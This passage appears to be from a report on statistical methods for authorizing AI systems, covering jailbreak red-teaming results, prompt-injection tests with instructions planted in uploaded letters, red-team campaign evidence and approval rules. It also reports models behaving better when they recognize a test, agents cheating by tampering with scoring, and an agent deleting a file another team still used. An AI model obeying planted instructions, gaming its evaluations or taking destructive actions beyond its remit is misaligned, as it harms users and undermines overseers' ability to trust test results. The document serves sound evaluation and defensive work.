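An agency can also set a limit on the share of separate attempts that find a serious failure. FAR.AI's random attacks suit such a limit because nobody used the result of one attack to design the next. If the limit were 1%, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass even if judged by the upper 95% confidence bound, which is 0.3% after 1,000 attacks without a universal jailbreak.

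That bound assumes that the scoring was accurate, though. FAR.AI's automated judge missed about 24% of the responses that human reviewers considered successful jailbreaks. At that error rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted.

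### Measuring the effort to find a failure

When a red team eventually breaks nearly every system, the time it needs may be the most useful result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The effort varied enormously:

| Broke sooner | Expert time | Lasted longer | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
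| A leading model, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Another leading model released six months later, on biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests | 10 minutes | The same model, on biological misuse | 5 hours |
| A model whose weights anyone can download | 20 minutes | A well-defended closed model | 5 hours |

If an agency required at least one hour of expert effort, the model in the middle row would pass for biological misuse and fail for other harmful requests. An agency that sets a threshold in hours therefore has to specify which kind of misuse it covers.

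Luck also affects how long a search takes. If the time to find a jailbreak varies like the wait for a random event, a model that takes 2 hours and 20 minutes to break on average would last seven hours about 5% of the time, so one long search is weak evidence that a model would usually last that long. The gap between ten minutes and seven hours is harder to attribute to luck. Under the same assumption, if the two models were equally hard to break, a gap that large in the later model's favour would occur only about 2% of the time.

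Even an accurate figure needs interpretation. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required a new technique, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer. But if someone then posts the jailbreak on a forum, later attackers don't have to spend those seven hours. The institute also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the measurement doesn't show whether the information the model gives is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

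The figure can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to GPT-5.5 with its earlier safeguards.

FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives a lower limit of more than $14,000, because the search ended without finding one. A lower limit is a sensible way to report a clean result. A red team that finds nothing in 40 hours can likewise report how long it searched and let the agency judge whether a likely attacker would give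 up sooner.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's central idea is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds that a system is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. A test has one ceiling for evidence that the system is acceptable and another for evidence that it is unsafe. For a fixed list of prompts, a clean result is the strongest evidence that the system is acceptable. The test's design and budget determine this ceiling, and relabelling or combining the scores afterwards cannot raise it.

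Kaur calculates it with the same likelihood ratio as in the cost-based standard. If an unsafe system fails on a share p of prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often, a clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, which is roughly e^(−np/2) when p is small.

AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result on all 520 divides the odds that the system is unsafe by about 14. If p is 0.1%, it divides them by only 1.3, so an agency that started with even odds would still put the chance that the system is unsafe at 44%.

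Now suppose the system fails exactly once. The chance of this is n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1) for the unsafe system, and the same expression with p/2 in place of p for the acceptable one. Dividing the two shows that one failure multiplies the odds by

2 · [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^(n−1).

The table shows how each result would change the odds that the system is unsafe:

| Failure rate of an unsafe system | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
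|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divides the odds by 13.7 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | Divides the odds by 3.7 | Divides them by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | Divides the odds by 1.3 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Divides the odds by 1.03 | Multiplies them by 1.9 |

A single failure in 520 prompts can be evidence of safety. A system that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one would fail two or three times, so one failure fits the acceptable system better. This comparison considers only the failure rate. If the failure was a case opened in the wrong person's name, the agency has also learned that this can happen, and it may have a rule against it.

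A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight at what Kaur calls the crossing rate. On a logarithmic scale, the clean result shifts the odds down by about np/2. The single failure shifts them up by ln 2 and down by about np/2. The two shifts are the same size when np/2 = ln 2 − np/2, which gives

p = ln 2 / n.

For 520 prompts, the crossing rate is 0.133%. A clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm if unsafe systems fail more often than that, and weaker if they fail less often. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. I find the argument convincing for common failures but less so for rare ones, which are often the harms that worry officials most.

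### What a clean test entitles a developer to claim

Kaur turns these calculations into a "claims ladder", which lists how many clean, independent trials each claim requires. Some of its rows are:

| Claim | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a calculated bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds that the system is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
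| An unsafe system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds that the system is unsafe have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

A developer can always make the claim in the top row, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% after 20 clean trials and 0.57% after a clean run of AdvBench's 520 prompts. A developer worried about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts could report the AdvBench bound, but could not claim to have shown that the harm is rare enough.

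Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest practical test. A clean result on a test of that size can halve the odds that a system is unsafe only if unsafe systems fail at least once in about 72,000 prompts. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop building longer prompt lists and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Another option is to count something more common. Suppose the benefits assistant almost never opens a case in the wrong name, but sometimes retrieves the wrong person's record and then corrects itself. Testers could count these near misses and learn something from a few hundred trials. The agency would then need a separate reason to believe that fewer near misses mean fewer wrongly opened cases.

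A clean result also covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two public lists of attack prompts, AdvBench and one other, with 9,089 real questions sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Because the real questions came from ordinary use, this difference doesn't make the benchmark prompts bad attacks. Checking whether the lists resemble what attackers send would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

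### How a good red team can beat a long list

A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts, provided that it succeeds more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a serious failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

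(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Suppose the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign then multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Kaur expresses this as log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure that unsafe systems show 0.1% of the time.

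If the team instead succeeds against 90% of both kinds of system, a clean campaign is equally likely with either kind. It multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.1, which is 1, and so yields zero bits. If the team succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems and 90% of unacceptable ones, five clean campaigns yield only 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign by the team that succeeds against 10% of acceptable systems.

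By the same reasoning, a finding multiplies the odds that the system is bad by q₁/q₀. This ratio is nine for the team that breaks 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones, and one for the team that breaks everything. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so breaking another one does little to separate good systems from bad ones. The number of hours it needed is more informative. FAR.AI's weaker attackers, who work from a fixed set of techniques, also separate models quite well. An agency may therefore want a very strong attacker to find out what could go wrong, and a more limited one to help choose between suppliers.

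### Why a campaign counts as one trial

In the formula above, a trial is a whole campaign. Suppose an expert sends the benefits assistant 100 messages in a week, basing each one on the replies to earlier messages. If the expert started with the wrong idea, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts them as one trial, and thinks that counting them as 100 is the most likely way for testers to misuse the method in their own favour.

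A hundred independent trials without a failure would give an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3% on the failure rate. After one clean campaign, the bound on the chance that another such campaign would find a failure is 95%, which is almost no information. Five clean campaigns lower the bound to 45%, and it takes 29 to get it below 10%. Few agencies will pay for 29 campaigns, so they will have to rely on how well each campaign separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones.

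To count as a new trial, a campaign has to start from scratch, with a different person or random starting point and no shared notes. Even then, the campaigns may not be fully independent. On Kaur's figures, five clean campaigns by the 90% and 10% team would yield 15.85 bits of evidence, dividing the odds that the system is unsafe by about 59,000. This would be far too optimistic if the 10% of unsafe systems that the team misses all have a weakness its methods can't find, because later campaigns would miss it too and add very little evidence. Hiring a team that works differently would probably help more.

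### Testing the red team on a known weakness

An agency can't judge how much a clean result proves without knowing how often the red team finds real failures. Kaur proposes a positive control, which is a system already known to be unsafe. The benefits agency could copy the assistant, switch off the check that matches a case to the logged-in claimant, and give the red team both versions without saying which is which. If the team finds nothing in either, its clean result for the real assistant is very weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Kaur says that AI laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

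FAR.AI's comparison served as an unplanned check on the attack tools. The attacks that failed against Fable 5 succeeded against Grok 4.5, so the tools can evidently find serious failures. Fable 5 might still have weaknesses that these tools don't test for.

A few controls give only rough estimates of q₁ and q₀. If the team breaks nine out of ten unsafe systems, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it breaks one out of ten acceptable systems, the interval for q₀ runs from nearly zero to about 45%. With the least favourable values in both intervals, a clean campaign yields about 0.3 bits instead of 3.17. The agency couldn't rule out this pessimistic combination from only 20 systems.

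Controls can also be too easy, because switching off a safeguard leaves an obvious weakness, while the weaknesses in a finished product are the ones its developers missed. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. The team would then find fewer failures in the real target than its record against the controls suggests, and the formula would overstate the strength of a clean result. Acceptable controls are even harder to obtain, because someone has to establish that a system is acceptable before using it to judge the test.

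### The assumptions behind Kaur's numbers

Kaur acknowledges that these results depend heavily on assumptions. The failure rates come from a small number of published estimates, and nobody knows the true rates for the most serious harms. The 90% and 10% success rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The prompt calculations also assume that trials are independent, and similar prompts reduce the effective sample size.

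Most rows of the claims ladder also depend on defining an acceptable system as one that fails half as often as an unsafe one, so an agency that uses a different definition would need to recalculate those rows.

The limit for rare harms might also move. Kaur's argument assumes that a failure ten times as rare takes about ten times as many trials to find. An attacker who learns from each reply might need fewer, and Kaur says that showing this would move the limit. Adapted attacks have already exposed many weaknesses that fixed lists missed, although those weaknesses were often common once someone knew where to look. It is much less clear how well attackers can find failures that remain rare under any attack.

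### When two attack success rates are comparable

Red teams often report an attack success rate, which agencies use to compare systems. Chouldechova and colleagues say this comparison is valid only if the two rates estimate the same quantity and the measurements are accurate enough to reflect it.

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, and the rates in a comparison by Huang and colleagues do not. It reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another, both against Meta's Llama 2. The method with the 89% rate had 392 attempts at each harmful request and could use the best, while the other method had only one attempt. If a single attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

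Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending a smaller version of Llama 2 each harmful request 50 times, without a jailbreak. At least one of the 50 replies counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had reached 88% against the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of that method's apparent success might have come from repeated attempts.

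The measurement condition can fail even when two systems face identical attacks. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against both, and the automated judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. For the first system, the judge recognizes 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it recognizes 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. With a limit of 50%, the first system passes and the second fails, although they are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

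In FAR.AI's first round of human checks, reviewers found that its automated judge had missed 25% of the successful jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and 32% of those against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found only five successes against GPT-5.5, and the judge had missed all five. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the misses are a reason to have people read some of the replies when an automated judge reports a nearly perfect score.

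People may also disagree about what the judge should count. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines the different criteria for harm that red-teaming papers use, and notes that people in different cultures may judge the same reply differently. Some lists include barely harmful requests. One list that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

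### Scale's test of cyber misuse

In September 2026, Scale put 1,849 human-written, hacking-related prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

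These rates are easier to compare than most because all six models were tested with the same prompts and the same definition of a violation. A gap between 44% and 1% is also hard to attribute to ordinary judge error. Smaller differences among the closed models would need more careful interpretation, particularly if the judge made more mistakes with some models than with others. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when readers conclude that models differ widely and need checking.

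The test used a sample of prompts in single-turn conversations. An attacker who continued the conversation might get much more out of the models that scored below 1%. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and having security experts judge what it builds. The published rates also don't show how many of the violations were critical, so an agency with a severity rule couldn't apply it to the 44% or the 1%.

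A model can have a low violation rate because it refuses too many requests. Most people who ask AI models for security help are developers, students and defenders, and Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. An agency that limits violations therefore also needs to limit wrongful refusals.

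## Combining the results, and how the thresholds change the decision

The benefits agency's chief information officer now has three kinds of evidence for deciding whether to authorize the assistant. Suppose the assistant answered 930 of 1,000 new housing questions correctly. Testers also hid instructions in 500 uploaded letters, and the assistant followed them in six cases. Twenty independent red-team campaigns found no serious failure, such as a case opened in the wrong person's name. Before testing, the agency had set thresholds of at least 92% accuracy and at most 3% attack success.

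| Test | Observed result | 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93% | At least 91.5% |
| Successful attacks | 1.2% | At most 2.4% |
| Campaigns that found a serious failure | 0% | At most 13.9% |

The assistant's observed results meet both thresholds. If the agency instead requires the bounds to meet the thresholds, accuracy falls just short, though 935 correct answers would have been enough. A common approximation puts the accuracy bound at 91.7%, which also fails. The attack bound passes with a 3% threshold but would fail with a 2% threshold. The clean campaigns are weaker evidence than they look, because one campaign in seven could still find a serious failure.

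The agency also has to decide how to combine the three results. It could require the system to pass every test, add the results into one score, rank them by priority, or use them as evidence for separate claims in an argument.

### Requiring every test to pass

An all-must-pass rule authorizes a system only if it meets every threshold. It suits harms that should not be traded off against each other. For example, if the assistant sends a claimant's case to a stranger, its excellent answers to other people do not help that claimant.

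The rule also keeps false passes under control. Suppose each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that is unacceptable on the quality it measures. An assistant that is too easy to hijack has to get through the attack test, whatever else it has to do, so

P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the attack test) ≤ 5%.

Adding tests can only lower this probability, even if the tests are related, so the agency doesn't need to make each one stricter to account for the number of tests. Statisticians call a rule that requires passing every test an intersection-union test. Retesting a system until it passes raises the probability.

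The 5% limit applies only to the qualities the agency tests. It also applies to each quality separately, so a system just inside every limit could still do more total harm than the agency is willing to accept.

Good systems pay for this protection. If three independent tests each pass a good system 90% of the time, it passes all three with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The problem gets worse as the agency adds tests:

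| Number of independent tests | Each passes a good system 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If three tests each have a 90% pass rate and their results are related, the share of systems that pass all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% when the same systems fail every test and 70% when no system fails more than one.

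A good assistant would often fail the benefits agency's own tests. The agency compares confidence bounds with limits of 92% for accuracy, 3% for attacks and 15% for campaigns. An assistant that is right 94% of the time, obeys 1% of planted instructions, and has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any campaign would pass the accuracy test about 77% of the time, the attack test 93% and the campaigns 82%, but all three only 59% of the time. With 3,000 questions instead of 1,000, it would almost always pass the accuracy test, and its chance of passing all three would rise to about 76%. An agency that requires systems to pass every test should therefore budget for larger tests, or good systems will keep failing by chance.

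### Separate limits for fingerprint and face sensors

Phone makers already work with a rule of this kind. Google's compatibility rules for Android 15, released in 2024, set separate limits on two ways the wrong person could get past a fingerprint or face sensor. In the strongest class of sensor, a random stranger may succeed in at most 1 in 50,000 attempts, and an easily made fake, such as a printed photograph, in at most 7%. The middle class has the same limit for strangers but allows such fakes to succeed up to 20% of the time.

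The class determines what the phone may use the sensor for. Apps can use a sensor in the strongest class to unlock the cryptographic keys that protect a bank account. A sensor in the weakest class can unlock the phone, but apps can't use it to check who is holding the phone. A sensor that fails the strictest spoofing limit can therefore still be used where less is at stake.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without a password, certifies biometric components in a similar way. Accredited laboratories measure how often a component accepts the wrong person, how often it rejects the right one, and how often it accepts a fake, with a separate limit for each.

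It makes sense to keep these limits separate, because a sensor can be very good at telling strangers from the owner and still accept a photograph of the owner. The limits also need tests of very different sizes. If none succeed, it takes about 150,000 independent attempts to show at 95% confidence that strangers succeed less than once in 50,000 attempts, but only 42 to show that a fake succeeds less than 7% of the time. A laboratory could get about 150,000 pairs by comparing 548 people with one another, although pairs that share a person aren't fully independent.

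AI systems have no equally established scheme, but *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes one. The scheme would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. By default, a high-risk system must meet the threshold on all five. If human safety is at stake, the lower confidence bound of each score must also meet its threshold. The outcome is approval, approval with conditions, or denial.

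Saparning specifies this method but reports no trial of it. Some details also need work. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires the risk score to be at or above its threshold, so the rule makes sense only if higher scores mean safer systems. The formula covers only approval and denial, so the criteria for approval with conditions have to be set in each policy.

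### Adding the results into one score

A composite score lets a strong result make up for a weak one, which is reasonable when the harms are of the same kind. If wrong answers about payment dates and about office hours both waste claimants' time on the phone, the agency can weight them by the minutes lost and limit the total. A composite can also keep a good system from failing because of bad luck on one small test. Saparning would allow weighted scores for low-risk administrative uses.

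The danger is that a high average can hide a very poor result. A scheme for grading models that make predictions about patients shows how this happens. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, describes a score with four parts, each running from 0 to 1:

- resistance to small input changes calculated to mislead the model (35% of the total)
- resistance to attempts to find out whose records trained it (25%)
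- calibration, or how well its stated probabilities match what happens (20%)
- how far an input has to move before the prediction changes (20%)

The weighted total runs from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more means the model is ready for production, 65 to 80 is conditional, and anything lower is "not recommended". Eniolade gives reference scores for six models, three that diagnose breast cancer and three that predict deaths in intensive care. The last column below shows the result of applying a different rule to the same scores, one that requires at least 0.4 on every part.

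| Model | Misleading inputs | Privacy | Calibration | Distance | Total | Composite verdict | At least 0.4 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, basic | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.8 | Not recommended | Fail |
| Cancer, recalibrated | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.2 | Conditional | Fail |
| Cancer, hardened | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.4 | Production | Pass |
| Intensive care, basic | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.6 | Not recommended | Fail |
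| Intensive care, recalibrated | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.6 | Not recommended | Fail |
| Intensive care, hardened | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.7 | Conditional | Pass |

The composite score did catch the basic cancer model, which had almost no resistance to misleading inputs. But a model with no such resistance and perfect marks on the other three parts would still score 65, which counts as conditional. A model with a zero for calibration and perfect marks elsewhere would score 80 and count as ready for production, even though its stated probabilities might be badly wrong. Requiring a minimum score on each part would prevent this, and the composite would still be useful for ranking the models that pass.

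Eniolade's experiment tested whether AI agents could carry out the audit, not whether 80 and 65 are good thresholds. Three models each made 18 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got full marks every time, and GPT-4o did so 11 times. In one of its failures, GPT-4o got all four parts right but added them up incorrectly, reporting 34.8 instead of 56.8.

The marking's tolerance for errors could matter more. It accepts any part within 0.10 of the reference value, so an agent could report the basic cancer model's resistance as 0.104 instead of 0.004 and get full credit. Eniolade acknowledges this and notes that no agent did so. An agent could also overstate the last two parts for the hardened intensive care model by 0.10 each, which would raise the total from 77.7 to 81.7 and change the verdict from "conditional" to "production". The agent would still get full marks, because the marking allows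 the total to be off by five points.

### Approve, reject or send for review

Many schemes include a verdict between approval and rejection, so that a person reviews the borderline cases. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a simple version for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is approved automatically, and one that passes fewer than 80% is rejected. An agent that scores in between gets a conditional verdict, and a suitably authorized person has to approve it before launch.

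The rule pools every scenario into one pass rate, so it works like a composite score weighted by the number of tests of each kind. The benefits assistant gave 930 right answers, resisted 494 attacks and withstood 20 campaigns. It passed 1,444 of 1,520 scenarios, or exactly 95%, so it gets automatic approval. If the agency leaves out the campaigns, the same assistant passes 1,424 of 1,500, or 94.9%, and needs a review. A developer could also raise the pass rate by adding more scenarios of a kind its agent handles well.

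Pooling treats every failed scenario as equally bad. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank's screening agent that handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a setting stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. If those were 29 separate cases, the pass rate was 93%, so the agent would have been eligible for conditional approval. The bank is legally liable for each missed match, so it would probably want a separate rule that blocks the launch if the agent misses even one.

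With a small test, the middle band offers less protection than it seems to. In a test of 30 scenarios, an agent must pass at least 29 for automatic approval. An agent that fails 10% of the time, twice the allowance, would be approved automatically 18% of the time, sent to review 79% of the time and rejected 3% of the time. Reviewers would therefore usually decide whether to authorize such an agent, and if they approve everything they receive, the pass threshold is effectively 80%.

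Tuan and Sanyal ran a substantial pilot of ways to write test scenarios, but they did not test the approval rule. They generated 1,800 scenarios and checked them against 125 legal and regulatory requirements. Their method covered 48% of the requirements, compared with 33% for a method based on imaginary users, but it did no better than ordinary prompting after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They also planted 25 faults in the agents, and the four methods caught between 40% and 57% of them on average. An agent could therefore pass 95% of such a suite and still have serious undetected faults. The proposed certificate would require scenarios that cover 95% of the rules, far more than any method in the pilot covered.

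### Ranking the results by priority

Under a strict order of priority, an agency compares systems on the most important result first and uses the next one only to break a tie. Saparning suggests this method for national security systems, with human control and auditability ahead of everything else. It works best when the agency must choose between systems and believes that no gain on a lesser quality could justify a loss on the most important one.

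If resistance to attacks comes first, though, chance can easily decide the outcome. Suppose a rival assistant obeyed five of the 500 planted instructions instead of six, but answered only 85% of questions correctly. The agency would have to choose the rival because of a single instruction. It could treat small differences as ties, but the resulting rankings can be inconsistent. With a margin of one percentage point, attack rates of 1% and 1.8% tie, as do 1.8% and 2.6%, yet 1% beats 2.6%. A simpler solution is to require every candidate to meet the attack limit, then choose the most accurate one that does.

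For a single system, the order can determine what happens after it fails a test. The benefits agency might refuse authorization if the assistant exceeds its limit for serious failures or attacks, but allow it to launch with a prominent link to the official guidance if it misses only the accuracy threshold. The assistant would get this conditional approval if the agency used the confidence bounds and a 15% limit for campaigns.

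Testing in order can also save money, since testers can stop at the first failure. Twenty red-team campaigns cost much more than a list of questions, so an agency might run the questions first even if it cares more about the campaigns. As long as the system has to pass every test, the order doesn't affect the verdict.

### Building an argument from separate claims

The other approaches need results that fit into a formula. A structured argument, which Kapusta and colleagues call an assurance case, can also use evidence such as a design review or a record of who has permission to change the system. Its main claim is that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk, within a defined scope. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.

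For the benefits assistant, one claim might be that it answers housing questions reliably, supported by the 1,000 questions. Another might be that hidden instructions rarely work, supported by the 500 letters. A third might be that even a hidden instruction that works can't open a case for somebody else, which none of the three tests measured directly. Requiring every test to pass would never have revealed this gap, because that rule applies only to tests somebody thought of.

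The argument also has to show how the claims fit together. Suppose a filter misses 10% of hidden instructions and a permission check fails to stop 20% of improper actions. If the two safeguards fail independently, 2% of attacks get past both. But the attacks that get past the filter may be the same ones that get past the check. Srivastava points out that without evidence of independence, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The agency can find out by testing both safeguards together.

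Kapusta and colleagues expect this approach to save work because a team can reuse its existing safety and security reports as evidence. They propose it for the US Department of Defense and leave templates and examples to future work.

Its weakness is that it has no fixed pass mark. A skilful writer can make thin evidence sound convincing, and two reviewers may disagree about whether an argument holds. The chief information officer would need someone with the time and independence to look for flaws in the argument.

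### R-BED's statuses, rules and outcomes

Srivastava's R-BED addresses this weakness by adding fixed rules to the argument. Each claim gets one of four statuses. A claim is "supported" if the evidence is adequate for the stated users, versions and period, "refuted" if the evidence shows a violation, and "unresolved" if the evidence is too weak to decide. It can be marked "not applicable" only with a documented reason.

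Eight rules then limit what the official may do:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A named person authorizes the system, with a date and an expiry |
| 2 | The record lists what would invalidate the authorization and how the organization would notice |
| 3 | No full deployment if an important claim is refuted, or if a claim that something never happens is refuted or unresolved; thresholds come before tests |
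| 4 | No full deployment while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved |
| 5 | A restricted launch has limits on scope, scale, time and users, and a proven safeguard blocks any unresolved route to severe harm |
| 6 | A safeguard counts only if evidence shows that it works, and limits on the system's authority sit outside the model |
| 7 | For severe harms, some evidence comes from outside the building team, and the approver is neither the evaluator nor the business owner |
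| 8 | The record gives residual risk as an upper bound or admits that nobody has estimated it |

The official can deploy the system, restrict it, escalate the decision to a higher authority, send the system back for repair, or stop it.

Srivastava illustrates the rules with an imaginary customer service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, a planted note makes the agent request a refund above its limit, which refutes the claim that notes can't override the policy. A second claim is that the system blocks such refunds. None of 25 forced attempts to complete one succeeds, but the upper confidence bound on the success rate is 13.7%, above the 10% threshold, so this claim is unresolved. The team then adds an independent check outside the model. None of 60 new attempts succeeds, which lowers the bound to 6.0% and supports the claim.

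The agent still can't go into full use. The company has banned unauthorized refunds outright, and it has no evidence from realistic operation that none will occur. Rule 3 allows at most a restricted launch, which covers 5% of customer requests for 30 days. Rule 5 requires blocking the harm, which the new check does. The 5% limit wouldn't satisfy that rule by itself, because it only reduces the number of people exposed.

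The rules would leave the benefits assistant's accuracy claim unresolved and support the claim about attacks. The claim about attacks would also be unresolved if the agency wanted to show that fewer than 10% of campaigns would find a serious failure, because the bound is 13.9%. A case opened in the wrong name reveals private information and can't easily be undone, so rule 4 prohibits full deployment. The agency could still let the assistant answer questions if it removes the permission to open cases and tests that the removal works.

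This seems a better decision than simply passing or failing the assistant. Claimants get help with their questions, and the agency doesn't take a risk it has barely tested. If the assistant kept scoring 93%, a test of a little over 2,000 questions would raise the lower bound to 92% and settle the accuracy claim.

The rules for outright bans are harder to apply because clean trials alone can't show that a ban will hold. Rule 3 could block a system forever unless the agency decides in advance what other evidence would be enough.

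R-BED has not been tested on real decisions either. Srivastava's example uses invented numbers, and a script confirms only that the arithmetic is right. Seven hypotheses still need testing, including that the rules stop decisions experts consider unsupported without stopping too many good ones. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

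### Twelve verdicts on the same assistant

The next table applies these rules to the assistant's results. The first composite weights accuracy at 50%, resisting attacks at 30% and clean campaigns at 20%. The second weights them at 80%, 15% and 5%.

| Rule | Thresholds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass, observed results | 92% accuracy, 3% attacks, no serious failure | Pass |
| All must pass, observed results | 92% accuracy, 1% attacks, no serious failure | Fail on attacks |
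| All must pass, confidence bounds | 92% accuracy, 3% attacks, 15% of campaigns | Fail on accuracy |
| All must pass, confidence bounds | 91% accuracy, 3% attacks, 15% of campaigns | Pass |
| All must pass, confidence bounds | 91% accuracy, 2% attacks, 15% of campaigns | Fail on attacks |
| All must pass, confidence bounds | 91% accuracy, 3% attacks, 10% of campaigns | Fail on campaigns |
| First composite, observed results | 95 | Pass, with 96.1 |
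| Second composite, observed results | 95 | Fail, with 94.2 |
| Pooled pass rate, with campaigns | 95% and 80% | Approved, with 95.0% |
| Pooled pass rate, without campaigns | 95% and 80% | Conditional, with 94.9% |
| Priority order, confidence bounds | 15% of campaigns, then 3% attacks, then 92% accuracy | Conditional |
| R-BED | 92% accuracy, 3% attacks, 10% of campaigns | Restrict to answering questions |

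None of these thresholds is absurd, so a team that chose its rule after seeing the results could get almost any verdict it wanted. The agency therefore has to fix and record beforehand the thresholds, the weights, which tests count, and whether it will compare observed results or confidence bounds.

Small changes in a threshold matter so much because the assistant's results are close to several thresholds. If it had answered 97% of the questions correctly, most of the disagreement over accuracy would disappear. The doubt about serious failures would remain, because it comes from having only 20 campaigns.

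### Which models a cheating limit would admit

Published test results from December 2026 show the same sensitivity in real models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

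Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table shows whether eight of them would pass under each of three possible limits, using some of the rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Cheating rate | 1% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
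| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

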